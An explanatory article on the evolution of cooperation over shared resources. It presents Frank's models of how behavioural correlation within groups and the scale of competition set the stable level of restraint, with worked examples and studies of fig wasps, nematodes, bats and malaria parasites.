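# How the scale of competition and behavioural correlation within groups determine whether cooperation evolves

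## Shared resources and the conflict between individual and group success

The theory of the evolution of cooperation describes when natural selection, a process in which some individuals outbreed others, favours individuals that show restraint or help others. Much of it concerns shared resources. Cattle graze one pasture, neighbouring trees compete for light, and several strains of a parasite may live in one host. Each user can take little and keep the resource productive, or take more than its neighbours and deplete it. Which behaviour evolves depends mainly on how similarly the members of a group behave, and on whether an individual competes for its place in the next generation with its neighbours or with the whole population. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, combined these two factors in a mathematical model in the 1990s, and biologists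 have since tested its predictions on microbes and people.

### Why success is relative

In this theory, fitness means an individual's contribution of offspring, or of copies of its behaviour, to the next generation, relative to others. If each bearer of a behaviour leaves three offspring, the behaviour becomes more common when the average individual leaves two and rarer when the average individual leaves four. Whether a behaviour is advantageous therefore depends on the population used to calculate the average.

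That choice matters a great deal once individuals live in separate groups, each with its own resource patch. Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, contrasts rapacious individuals, which extract resources fast and wastefully, with prudent individuals, which use them slowly and efficiently. Rapacious individuals leave more offspring than prudent ones in the same patch, but a patch full of prudent individuals sends out more offspring than a patch full of rapacious ones.

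A hypothetical example shows how both statements can be true at once. Two patches each hold ten individuals, and a rapacious individual always gets twice the share of a prudent neighbour. Patch A has eight prudent members and produces 120 offspring. Patch B has two prudent members and produces only 36, because its rapacious majority has overused the food.

| | Prudent members before | Offspring produced | Offspring of prudent members | Prudent share after |
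|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 8 of 10 | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| Patch B | 2 of 10 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| Both patches | 10 of 20 | 156 | 84 | 54% |

The share of prudent individuals falls in patch A (from 80% to 67%) and in patch B (from 20% to 11%), yet it rises in the population as a whole (from 50% to 54%). Most prudent individuals live in the more productive patch, and this outweighs what they lose to their neighbours. If offspring stay where they were born, generation after generation, the rapacious type keeps gaining within each patch until hardly any prudent individuals remain. Prudence persists only if new groups form and again bring similar individuals together. Frank expects rapacity to have the advantage in most cases, because competition within patches is usually more frequent than competition between them.

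### Hardin's pasture and its use in biology

The bad outcome is usually called the tragedy of the commons, after the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin pictured a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing does damage of about −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so with ten of them he bears about a tenth. He adds the animal. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and they keep adding animals until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. He recommended private property for resources that people can fence, and laws or taxes for those they cannot, such as air and water.

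Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, point out that Hardin cited work on how bird populations limit their numbers but did not extend his argument to other species. Biologists did so mostly from the late 1990s on. They use "tragedy of the commons" for cases in which competition over a resource shrinks the resource and lowers the fitness of everyone in the group.

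The definition covers more than overgrazing. Tall trees shade their neighbours, so selection favours taller trees, and the whole stand puts resources into trunks instead of seed. This competition wastes growth without using up the light. Rankin and colleagues distinguish collapsing tragedies, in which the resource disappears, from component tragedies, in which the group persists at a lower level. Their example of collapse is the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells build a joint structure to release spores. Cells that don't help build it make more spores, and they can spread until the population dies out. In *Melipona* bees, by contrast, more females become queens than the colony needs, but the colony survives. Component tragedies are probably much more common, although the evidence is biased because collapsed populations are no longer there to study.

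Hardin's herdsman tries to increase the number of his own cattle. If we apply the argument to evolution, success depends on how many cattle he has relative to his rivals, so it matters who those rivals are. If he competes only with others who use the same pasture, overgrazing harms them all equally and doesn't reduce his relative success. If his rivals graze other pastures, damage to his own pasture puts him at a disadvantage, so restraint has some benefit.

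### Parasites that share a host

Parasites are a good example because a host is a food supply with clear limits. *Models of Parasite Virulence* (Frank, 1996) starts with a single strain that has a host to itself. The strain must use up some of the host to reproduce and reach new hosts, but if it does so too fast, the host dies and transmission stops. Even a lone strain should therefore do some harm, which biologists call virulence. In Frank's simplest version, where harm rises in step with the rate of transmission, the strain does best when its infection lasts half as long as a harmless one would.

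If a second strain enters the same host and grows faster, the host dies early and both infections end. The slower-growing strain has given up growth without gaining a longer infection, and the faster-growing strain produces more offspring in the time they share. Infection by several strains should therefore select for greater virulence than infection by one.

Experiments on malaria in mice support part of this. De Roode, Pansini and colleagues (*Virulence and competitive ability in genetically diverse malaria infections*, 2005) infected laboratory mice with mixtures of strains of *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a rodent malaria parasite, and used a genetic test to count each strain. The more virulent strains had the advantage. The mix of strains in mosquitoes reflected the mix in the blood, so strains that outcompeted others inside the mouse also did better in transmission. *Virulence evolution in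 response to vaccination*, which summarises experiments on the same species, reports that the result held across mice of different genotypes and immune states.

*Within-host Competition Does Not Select for Virulence in Malaria Parasites* (Abkallo, Tangena et al., 2015) reports a different result in a related parasite, *Plasmodium yoelii*. The study paired a mild strain with each of three others that grow at very different speeds. Against a strain of intermediate virulence, the mild strain was undetectable from day 4 to day 14, but it reappeared on day 16 and was the only strain left by day 20, presumably because of the host's immune response. The most virulent strain did eliminate the mild one, but it killed every mouse on day 5. It also spread less well. In single-strain infections, it infected 56% of the mosquitoes that fed on day 3, while the mild strain infected all of them.

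This doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that fast growth and competitive success are separate things, which biologists have to check for each organism. The mosquitoes fed only on days 3 and 4, long before the mild strain's comeback, so nobody knows how many new infections the comeback would have caused. Mixing the strains did harm the hosts. Three of the four mice infected with both the mild and the middling strain died, while neither strain killed any mice alone.

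### Stable behaviour and help between relatives

Real users of a resource vary in how hard they exploit it, so they can't simply be classed as prudent or rapacious. In *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, Frank (2009) measures how hard an individual exploits the resource, here called its competitiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. He looks for the stable value, the level that no small deviation can beat once nearly everyone has it. This idea of stability comes from John Maynard Smith's work on evolutionary games.

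In a population of small groups where everybody is very restrained, a slightly greedier individual takes a larger share of a rich resource and barely harms it, so greed spreads. Where everybody is very greedy, the resource is so depleted that a larger share is worth little, and an individual that holds back slightly may gain more from the improvement in its group's resource than it loses in share. The stable level of competitiveness lies between these extremes, where the gain in share from a little more greed exactly balances the loss in the resource. The whole population might leave more offspring at a lower level, but the higher one is stable because no individual does better by moving to the lower level alone.

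A stable value also leaves open whether and how a population reaches it. When Frank (2025) simulated a version of the model over time, a type with the predicted stable value beat every other type he tried. But when the population contained only two types, one greedier and one more restrained than the stable value, the two could coexist.

However, behaviour is partly heritable, so the siblings of a restrained individual tend to be restrained as well, and if they live in the same group they share in the benefit. Hamilton's rule, worked out by the British biologist W. D. Hamilton, holds that helping spreads when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. For full siblings whose parents are unrelated, relatedness is one-half, because if one sibling carries a rare gene, the chance that the other has inherited it too is about one in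 two. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, half of three is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the behaviour spreads. If the sister can raise only 1.5 more, half of that is 0.75, and the behaviour dies out.

The same rule applies to restraint, where the cost is the share an individual gives up and the benefit is what this leaves for the others. Between strangers, relatedness is zero, so no benefit to them can make up for a cost to the helper. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, explains that relatedness measures how far the recipient departs from the population average in the same direction as the helper. Two individuals with zero relatedness can therefore still have genes in common, and the rule depends on the population used for comparison.

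### From Hamilton to Frank

The idea of counting benefits to relatives is older than Hamilton's rule. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher asked how caterpillars could evolve to taste bad, given that a bird has usually killed the caterpillar by the time it tastes it. He answered that the bird then leaves the rest of the brood alone. Fisher reckoned that protecting a brother counts half as much as protecting oneself, but a brood contains many brothers. Hamilton turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule in papers of 1963 and 1964. He also suggested that animals that move little should evolve to help their neighbours, since the neighbours would tend to be kin.

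The same decade brought a dispute over group selection, the idea that a trait can evolve because it helps the group that has it. In 1966 George Williams objected that individuals compete far more often than groups die out or split, so selection among individuals usually prevails. Most biologists came to agree with him. In 1975, however, Hamilton argued that helping requires that helpers tend to meet other helpers, and that kinship is only one way to bring this about. Helpers might also recognise each other or prefer the same habitat. He was willing to speak of group selection wherever there were clear groups. Frank thinks that the rival approaches nearly always predict the same outcome, and that much of the long dispute since then has been about which causes to name.

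In 1974 the zoologist Richard Alexander observed that neighbours are more likely than others to be relatives, but they also compete more directly with each other. He wrote that if relatedness and competition fade with distance in the same way, helping relatives cannot evolve. Theorists largely overlooked this problem until 1992, when Peter Taylor and, separately, David Sloan Wilson and colleagues found that in populations whose members move little, extra competition among neighbours can cancel the whole advantage of helping them.

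In *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites* (1994), Frank modelled parasites in a host and genes in a primitive cell as users of a shared resource, and found that their evolutionarily stable level of competitiveness equals one minus their relatedness. He and Taylor published a general method for such problems in 1996, and his 1998 book added the scale of competition. His later work is not restricted to kin, because any process that makes group members behave alike has the same effect as relatedness.

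Two questions therefore run through the whole subject, namely how alike the members of a group are and whom they compete against. If each patch holds five prudent and five rapacious individuals, the prudent share falls from 50% to 33%, no matter how much the patches produce. If the patches keep their original members but each fills exactly 90 places in the next generation, whatever its output, prudent individuals get 60 places from patch A and 10 from patch B, which is 70 out of 180, or 39%. Patch A still grows more than three times as much as patch B, but the extra growth no longer gives its prudent members more places.

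## Behavioural correlation within groups

Frank's basic model shows the effect of similarity on restraint most clearly. A large population is split into separate groups, each living on its own resource. In this version, every individual competes with the whole population for places in the next generation, so a more productive group sends out more offspring.

An individual's fitness, w, is the product of two factors:

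w = (x/y) × (1 − y)

Here x is the individual's own competitiveness and y is the average competitiveness of its group, itself included. The factor x/y is the individual's share of the resource relative to the group average. An individual with competitiveness 0.6 in a group that averages 0.5 gets 1.2 times the average share. The factor 1 − y is the value of the resource, which falls linearly as y increases.

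Suppose five strangers all have a competitiveness of 0.5, which gives each a fitness of 0.5. If one of them moves up to 0.6, the group average rises to 0.52. The greedier individual now has a fitness of (0.6/0.52) × 0.48, or about 0.55, and the other four drop to 0.46. The individual gains by being greedier, although the group as a whole produces less.

If all five start at 0.8, each has a fitness of 0.2. An individual that moves up to 0.9 has a fitness of 0.198, and one that moves down to 0.7 has 0.197. Both changes lower fitness, so 0.8 is the stable value for five strangers.

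### Deriving the stable value

The general result also depends on the behavioural correlation, r. When an individual's competitiveness rises by a small amount, the average competitiveness of its group tends to rise by r times that amount.

1. Multiplying out the formula gives w = x/y − x. If x rises and y stays the same, fitness changes at the rate 1/y − 1, which equals (1 − y)/y. If y rises and x stays the same, fitness changes at the rate −x/y².
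2. Since y moves by r for each unit of x, the total rate of change is (1 − y)/y − r(x/y²).
3. At the stable value nearly everyone behaves alike, so x and y both equal z*, and a small change brings neither gain nor loss: (1 − z*)/z* − r/z* = 0.
4. Multiplying by z* gives 1 − z* = r, or **z* = 1 − r**.

Below this value the rate of change is positive and selection increases competitiveness. Above it the rate is negative and selection reduces it.

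The equation in step 3 is Hamilton's rule for small changes. The cost of competing slightly less is a smaller share of the resource, which lowers an individual's fitness at the rate (1 − z)/z. A fall in the group's average competitiveness raises its fitness at the rate 1/z, partly because the resource improves and partly because its rivals take less. The average falls r times as fast as the individual's own competitiveness, so the benefit of competing less is r/z. For five strangers, r is 0.2, and at z = 0.8 the cost and benefit are both 0.25. At z = 0.5 the cost is 1 and the benefit is 0.4, so greater competitiveness spreads.

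When everyone has the stable value z*, fitness is 1 − z*, which equals r. A group with r = 0.2 therefore produces a fifth of what it could produce with full restraint. If r is 1, neighbours always behave the same way, so nobody can outcompete a neighbour and the only way to do better is to keep the resource productive.

### What r measures

In statistical terms, r is a regression coefficient. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of the average competitiveness of each individual's group against the individual's own competitiveness. If individuals that are 0.1 above the population average live in groups that are typically 0.06 above it, r is 0.6. r is also the share of the variation in competitiveness that lies between groups rather than within them, which links the model to theories of group selection.

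Since the individual belongs to its own group, r depends on group size as well as on the pairwise correlation ρ, the resemblance between two different members. In a group of N,

r = 1/N + ρ(N − 1)/N

The individual makes up 1/N of the group and matches itself perfectly, and the other members resemble it to the degree ρ. For five full siblings, ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. For five strangers, ρ is 0 and r is 0.2. The formula gives these values for other group sizes:

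| Group size | r, siblings | z*, siblings | r, strangers | z*, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Strangers show some restraint in small groups because each bears a large share of the damage it does. In a group of a hundred, this effect almost disappears, but siblings still show about half of full restraint.

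Foster, in *Diminishing returns in social evolution* (2004), explains that r suits behaviour that benefits the whole group, including the actor, such as building a nest or watching for predators. Grooming benefits only the others, so ρ is the right measure for it. Among strangers, selection can therefore favour some nest building but no grooming, unless the groomer benefits in return. The claim that cooperation is impossible at zero relatedness is always true for r, but not for ρ.

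### Where similarity comes from

Shared ancestry is the most common source of similarity, but Hamilton had already pointed to recognition and shared habitats too. In *Foundations of Social Evolution* (1998), Frank adds that one partner may force another to change its behaviour. He also extends the argument to partners of different species, such as a plant and its insect pollinator, which can't be kin in any useful sense.

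None of this requires individuals to know how similar their partners are. If a chick cannot tell full siblings, half siblings and a cuckoo apart, selection shapes its behaviour to fit the average relatedness in such nests. If it can, it can treat each one differently. But cheats can exploit individuals that choose partners by a visible sign. Biologists call such a sign a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its bearers both a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. A cheat that grew the beard but didn't help would receive help without giving any, and the beard would soon stop predicting behaviour.

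An outside party can also impose similarity. Leafcutter ants and their relatives grow fungus for food, and Frank predicted that they would benefit from keeping unrelated strains apart, because mixed strains waste resources competing with each other. The ants do keep them apart. A young queen takes fungus from the colony where she was born when she founds her own, and the ants spread chemicals from that fungus that stop other strains from growing.

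#### Why the similarity must be heritable

Group members can also behave alike for reasons that are not inherited. For example, a cold spring might make all five strangers in one patch feed slowly, while a warm one makes those in another patch feed fast. Estimating r from their observed behaviour would give a value close to 1. But an individual that inherits a tendency to feed 0.1 faster than average raises its group's average by only 0.02, because its neighbours are no more likely than anyone else to have inherited the same tendency. The r that matters for selection is therefore 0.2, and the stable value is 0.8.

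Frank defines r as the slope of a regression of the group's behaviour on the part of an individual's behaviour that the individual can pass on to its offspring. A habit can spread in the same way without genetic transmission if people copy those who do well and those who share the habit tend to end up in the same groups.

#### Correlated equilibrium

Game theory has a related idea, the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The usual example is a traffic light. Each of two drivers does best to obey the light if the other does, so they coordinate without any contact. Frank sees a close similarity between correlated equilibrium and relatedness. In both cases, an individual's own situation helps predict what its partners will do, and the stable behaviour makes the best use of that information.

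However, the two ideas differ when somebody deviates. A driver who runs a red light doesn't change what the other driver does, whereas an individual that inherits more greed than average tends to have greedier neighbours. When each user in a large group gains by taking more whatever the others do, a high r can sustain restraint but a shared signal cannot.

#### Help for a passive recipient

Hamilton's rule also covers a mother bird that feeds her chick, but the relatedness coefficient then has a different meaning. The chick does nothing in return, so it has no behaviour to compare with hers. The coefficient, which Frank writes as v, instead measures how much the chick's survival contributes to the spread of the mother's genes. Frank warns that the identical form of the two rules is misleading. In the model of the commons, r measures how similarity among group members affects an individual's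 own success, whereas v measures the value to the mother of another individual's success. When the similarity comes from shared ancestry, the two numbers are closely linked, which is one reason people often confuse them.

### What changes if the assumptions change

The result z* = 1 − r depends on Frank's assumptions that shares are proportional to competitiveness and that damage grows linearly. Foster replaced both assumptions with general curves and asked how close a group would come to its best possible output.

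The steepness of the straight lines does not affect how well groups do. Foster imagines two species of meerkat, in one of which each fight over breeding does twice as much harm to the colony. Members of that species evolve to compete half as much, so the total damage is the same and groups in both species reach the fraction r of their potential.

Curved returns do matter. If each additional effort to compete brings less extra share than the one before, individuals compete less. If each additional bit of restraint brings less extra benefit to the group, they compete slightly more, but a small amount of restraint already secures most of the benefit, so the group still does better. For five strangers, with r = 0.2, the curves that Foster used give these results:

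| Type of returns | Stable competitiveness | Group output, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, as in Frank's model | 0.80 | 20% |
| Competing brings mildly diminishing returns | 0.67 | 33% |
| Competing brings strongly diminishing returns | 0.46 | 54% |
| Restraint brings mildly diminishing returns | 0.82 | 33% |
| Restraint brings strongly diminishing returns | 0.85 | 56% |

(In the mild cases the share grows as 1 − (1 − z)² or the output as 1 − z². In the strong cases the exponent is 5.)

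Foster concludes that the tragedy of the commons is often "not so tragic", and his best example is the vampire bat. A bat that has gorged itself can't use all the blood efficiently, so it loses little by giving some away, while a starving bat gains a lot of survival time. About 18% of bats fail to feed on a given night, so the others need to give up only about a fifth of a meal each. Foster's model predicts nearly ideal sharing once relatedness exceeds about 0.05, and the average relatedness between two bats in a roost is 0.08 to 0.1. He assumes, though, that fed bats share with hungry ones indiscriminately, and that time to starvation is a good guide to reproduction.

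In Foster's model, accelerating returns make the tragedy worse, but he thinks diminishing returns are far more common. An enzyme that bacteria release, for instance, stops helping once something else limits their growth. Most of his cases, though, are plausible inferences from natural history, not measured curves. He suggested measuring such curves by feeding different amounts of an enzyme to yeast that cannot make it. Even if he is right about most species, higher r still brings a group closer to its potential, but groups with low r do less badly.

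Frank also assumed that the whole group shares the damage equally. Dionisio and Gordo, in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation* (2007), regard this as the source of the problem, and consider what happens when part of the damage falls on the individual that causes it, as when herdsmen fence off part of a pasture. If half of it does, the same derivation gives a stable competitiveness of 0.57 instead of 0.8 for a group of five strangers, and the group's output rises from 20% to 43% of its potential. Something similar may happen in the roots of legumes, where bacteria in small nodules supply the plant with nitrogen. If the plant sends more resources to the nodules that supply more nitrogen, bacteria that supply less receive less in return.

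#### Small and large differences

The derivation is exact only if individuals differ slightly, because it uses the expected group average and ignores the variation around it. In pairs of siblings, the stable competitiveness is 0.25, and everyone's fitness is then 0.75. For a rare individual with a competitiveness of 0.05, the formula gives a fitness of 0.45. The actual average is 0.62, because half of such individuals have a sibling like themselves and half have an ordinary one. This is still below 0.75, so the stable value holds.

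In other situations, whether correlation can start cooperation depends on how much the first cooperators differ from everyone else. Frank describes a game in which two partners can each keep a resource worth 1 or put it into a joint venture. If both contribute, each receives a, which is more than 1, and one who contributes alone gets nothing. Suppose a is 4 and nobody contributes yet. A rare individual that always contributes gets 4ρ on average, so contributing spreads if ρ is above 1/4. If a rare individual contributes only one time in ten, its partner also contributes at most one time in ten, even if the two are identical. Each contribution then returns at most 0.4, which is less than 1, and contributing dies out. Once nearly everyone contributes, nobody gains by stopping, even without correlation.

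### Policing

If r is low, a group can still avoid ruin when its members prevent each other from competing, which biologists call policing. Suppose policing represses a share p of the competition, so the group divides that part of the resource evenly and members compete only for the rest. Frank calculates that the effective correlation between the members' success is then p + (1 − p)r. If five strangers repress half of the competition, the effective correlation is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as for five siblings without policing.

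This figure shouldn't be put into the formula 1 − r, because policing blocks much of the damage that competing does, so selection favours individuals who compete harder. In Frank's model the five strangers evolve the highest possible competitiveness, 1, but half of it has no effect. The group therefore produces 50% of its potential, less what policing uses up, compared with 20% before. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, which bursts if brought to the surface, because if policing suddenly stopped, the group would be worse off than one that had never had any.

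Policing is also a shared good, so individuals might leave the work to others. Frank (2003) finds in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that policing can spread from nothing if r is less than 1 − c, where c is the cost to an individual of each unit of policing. If c is 0.5, policing can spread among five strangers (r = 0.2) but not among five siblings (r = 0.6), because siblings already hold back and there is less damage to prevent. Dionisio and Gordo find the same condition for the evolution of mechanisms that make individuals bear the damage they cause.

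Frank also predicts that group members with more strength or resources than others will do nearly all the policing. He describes an experiment on captive pigtailed macaques by Flack and colleagues (2005) that fits this prediction. Dominant males step into fights between lower-ranking monkeys and end them, usually without taking sides. When the researchers put these males behind a barrier, visible to the others but unable to intervene, aggression increased and play and grooming decreased. The experiment shows that policing by powerful individuals holds a group together. It didn't measure r or c, so it can't show that the condition for policing to spread is right.

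### Sons as competitors in fig wasps

Some insects allow a more direct test of the effect of r, because a mother's choice between sons and daughters has nearly the same structure as the commons. In many species a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the offspring mate there, and the mated daughters fly off. Sons produce nothing themselves and compete with the sons of other mothers for the daughters, which are the resource.

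Let x be the proportion of sons among a mother's offspring and y the average proportion in the group. Her success through sons is (x/y)(1 − y), as in the model of the commons, and her success through daughters is 1 − x. The same derivation gives a stable proportion of sons of (1 − r)/2. If the mothers are unrelated, r is 1/N and the stable proportion is (N − 1)/2N, which Hamilton published in 1967. A lone mother should have almost no sons, just enough to mate with her daughters. The proportion should be 25% with two mothers and 40% with five, and approach 50% in large groups.

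Fig wasps live almost exactly as Hamilton's model requires. A mated female enters a fig, lays her eggs and dies there. About four weeks later, the males emerge first and mate with the females inside the fig, and the females then leave to find other figs. When Frank controlled how many mothers entered each fig, the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers, which suggests that the wasps respond to the presence of others.

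The observed sex ratios match the predicted direction of change better than the predicted values. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, reports that the proportion of sons was consistently lower than earlier models predicted, and he derived new predictions from more realistic assumptions about the wasps. In his 1998 book he argues that this kind of theory should predict how behaviour changes when r changes, because biologists can rarely measure costs and benefits well enough to expect an exact match.

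That is reasonable, but a prediction of direction is easier to satisfy, and other explanations may predict the same direction. If mothers lay mostly sons first, and crowding leaves each of them room for fewer eggs, the proportion of sons will also rise with the number of mothers. Larval deaths can also make the sex ratio among adults differ from the ratio among eggs. The test varies r only through group size, so it doesn't show what happens when the mothers in a fig are more or less related to each other.

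### Nematodes that infect the wasps

The same wasps carry parasitic nematode worms, and each wasp species has its own nematode species. *Population Structure and the Evolution of Virulence in Nematode Parasites* (Edward Allen Herre, 1993) used them to test whether mixing between parasite families leads to greater harm. If only one wasp enters a fig, the young nematodes in it tend to descend from the worms she brought. If several enter, different families mix, and the nematodes that later share a host are less closely related. This lower r should favour parasites that take more from their hosts.

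Herre compared wasp species that differ in how often several mothers share a fig. He measured the virulence of their nematodes as the proportion of offspring that an infected wasp loses compared with an uninfected one. This measure is unusually good because, as Herre (1995) points out in *Factors affecting the evolution of virulence*, a mother enters one fig and dies in it, so a researcher can count all her offspring. The nematodes did more harm in species whose mothers shared figs more often, as the theory predicts.

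Opportunities for transmission also differ between these species. The young nematodes leave the fig on newly emerged female wasps. In a fig with one mother, only her daughters can carry them, so a nematode that reduces her brood also reduces its own young's chances of leaving. Where several mothers share a fig, the other mothers' daughters can carry its young too, so harming its own host reduces their chances less. This would increase virulence even if relatedness had no effect, and a comparison between species can't easily separate the two effects.

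Frank notes that the pattern doesn't show whether competition between unrelated families causes the harm. The experiments on malaria in mice examined that step directly. The more virulent strains outcompeted the less virulent ones in one parasite species, but not consistently in the other.

Herre's study also bears on an older belief that parasites become milder the longer they live with a host. Most species in this family of nematodes do their hosts no harm, so the ancestors of the wasp parasites were probably milder. Herre told Science (1993) that the worms seem to have become more harmful, although they may have lived with the wasps for some 40 million years.

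## The scale of competition: success measured against neighbours or against everyone

The result z* = 1 − r assumes that every individual competes with the whole population. A small example shows why this assumption matters. Two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators in one and two in the other. If nobody cooperated, everyone would have 10 offspring. Each cooperator gives up 1 offspring and creates 5 that its whole group shares equally, so it adds half an offspring to every member, including itself.

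In the group with eight cooperators, cooperation adds 4 offspring per member, so a cooperator has 10 − 1 + 4 = 13 offspring and a non-cooperator has 14. In the group with two cooperators, it adds only 1 per member, so a cooperator has 10 and a non-cooperator has 11.

| | Offspring of cooperators | Offspring of others | Total | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with eight cooperators | 8 × 13 = 104 | 2 × 14 = 28 | 132 | 78.8% |
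| Group with two cooperators | 2 × 10 = 20 | 8 × 11 = 88 | 108 | 18.5% |
| Both groups | 124 | 116 | 240 | 51.7% |

If all 240 offspring compete for the same places, cooperators rise from 50% of the population to 51.7%. If each group must supply half of the next generation, cooperators fall to 48.7%, the average of their shares of the two groups' offspring (78.8% and 18.5%). Population geneticists call these two arrangements hard and soft selection, respectively.

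Under both arrangements, the cooperators behave the same way and have one offspring fewer than their neighbours. The arrangements differ in how much an extra offspring adds to its parent's success. If each group fills ten places, an offspring from the more cooperative group has a 7.6% chance of getting one (10 out of 132), compared with 9.3% (10 out of 108) for an offspring from the other group. The additional offspring mostly take places from others in their own group.

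In an intermediate case, some of the places are divided equally between the two groups, and offspring from both groups compete for the rest. Cooperators stay at 50% if about 55% of the places are divided equally, and increase if fewer are.

### Adding the scale of competition to the model

Frank describes this range with a single number, the scale of competition s. He defines it as the probability that an individual ultimately competes only against members of its own group. With probability 1 − s, it competes against the wider population. Competition is fully global when s is 0 and fully local when s is 1. Fitness in the model of the commons then becomes

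w = (x/y)(1 − y) / [s(1 − y) + (1 − s)(1 − z*)]

The numerator is an individual's fitness in the basic model, and the denominator is the average fitness of its rivals. Shares within a group average 1, so the average fitness in the individual's own group is 1 − y. The average fitness in the whole population is 1 − z*, because nearly everyone has the stable competitiveness z*.

When s is 0, the denominator of the fitness expression is the same for everyone, and the model gives the same result as before. When s is 1, the value of the resource cancels out and fitness is just x/y. An individual then gains nothing from a richer resource, because its rivals benefit from it equally.

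The five strangers from the basic model show what lies between. All have a competitiveness of 0.8, which is the stable value under global competition, and one of them moves up to 0.9. Its fitness, which was 1 before the change, becomes:

- 0.99 if competition is fully global,
- 1.04 if half of it is local,
- 1.10 if it is fully local.

A change that doesn't pay under global competition therefore pays when half of the competition is local, so 0.8 is no longer stable.

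### Deriving the stable value

The formula for w only multiplies and divides its factors, so small percentage changes in them add up, and we can take the factors one at a time. Suppose everyone has competitiveness z*, and one individual raises its own by a tiny amount d. Its group's average then rises by rd, by the definition of the behavioural correlation r.

1. The individual's own competitiveness x rises from z* to z* + d. This increases w by the proportion d/z*.
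2. The group average y, by which we divide x, rises by rd. This reduces w by rd/z*.
3. The value of the resource, 1 − y, falls by rd. This reduces w by rd/(1 − z*).
4. The average fitness of the individual's rivals falls by srd, because only the share s of them belong to the group with the poorer resource. This increases w by srd/(1 − z*).

At the stable value these four effects add up to zero. Dividing by d gives

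1/z* − r/z* − r/(1 − z*) + sr/(1 − z*) = 0

The terms with z* at the bottom go on one side and the terms with 1 − z* on the other:

(1 − r)/z* = r(1 − s)/(1 − z*)

Multiplying both sides by z*(1 − z*) removes the fractions:

(1 − r)(1 − z*) = r(1 − s)z*

On the right, z* is the same as 1 − (1 − z*), so we can collect everything that contains 1 − z*:

(1 − z*)[1 − r + r(1 − s)] = r(1 − s)

The square bracket simplifies to 1 − rs, which gives the result:

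**1 − z* = r(1 − s)/(1 − rs)**

The left side of the second equation is what an individual gains by taking a larger share, and the right side is what it loses because the resource deteriorates. Local competition affects only the loss, which it multiplies by 1 − s.

The third equation is simpler when written as the ratio of restraint to competitiveness. Under global competition this ratio is r/(1 − r), and local competition multiplies it by 1 − s. With r = 0.5, for instance, the ratio is 1 under global competition, so restraint and competitiveness are equal. If 90% of the competition is local, the ratio falls to 0.1, which means a restraint of about 0.09.

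### How correlation and scale combine

The table shows the stable level of restraint, 1 − z*, which is also the share of its potential output that a group achieves.

| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0 |
| r = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| r = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 |

Correlation has less effect on restraint as competition becomes more local. Increasing r from 0.25 to 0.75 raises restraint by 0.50 when competition is global, 0.46 when half of it is local, 0.20 when 90% is local, and 0 when all of it is local. Local competition also reduces restraint by a larger proportion when correlation is low. At s = 0.5, restraint is 43% lower than under global competition when r = 0.25, but only 20% lower when r = 0.75.

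In the last column, restraint is zero for every value of r in the table. Frank makes the same point about groups whose output is fixed. Restraint can't make such a group more productive, so competition increases regardless of relatedness. Platt and Bever (2009), in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation*, take up Hamilton's example of siblings in the same womb. The siblings are certain to be close relatives, but they share a limited supply from their mother, and what one leaves can only go to another. Help between them is therefore unlikely to evolve.

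Correlation matters less under local competition, except in groups whose members are almost identical, such as bacteria that descend from a single cell. When 90% of competition is local (s = 0.9), raising r from 0 to 0.75 increases restraint to only 0.23, but raising r from 0.75 to 1 increases restraint from 0.23 to 1. A group in which r is exactly 1 shows full restraint at any s below 1, because nobody in it can outcompete a neighbour. To reach a restraint of 0.5, a group needs an r of 0.5 under global competition, 0.67 if half of the competition is local, and 0.91 if 90% of it is.

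The formula has no value when r and s are both 1, because it then gives zero divided by zero. All members of a group are identical and compete only with each other, so everyone has a relative fitness of 1 whatever they do. Selection doesn't favour any level of competitiveness over another. Close to this point, small differences in r and s have large effects:

| r | s | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
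| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

A biologist who knows only that a population has very similar neighbours and very local competition therefore can't predict how much restraint will evolve there. That depends on whether r or s is closer to 1, and field estimates are rarely accurate enough to tell.

### Relatedness to one's competitors

The same formula has a second interpretation, in which the two factors merge into one. In 1994 the evolutionary biologist David Queller proposed that Hamilton's rule still works under local competition if biologists measure relatedness relative to the helper's competitors rather than the whole population.

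Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, explain how to calculate relatedness from gene frequencies. Relatedness is (p_R − p)/(p_A − p), where p_A is the frequency of a gene in the actor, p_R its frequency in the recipients, and p its frequency in the population used for comparison. This ratio measures how far the recipients' gene frequency departs from the population average, relative to how far the actor's does.

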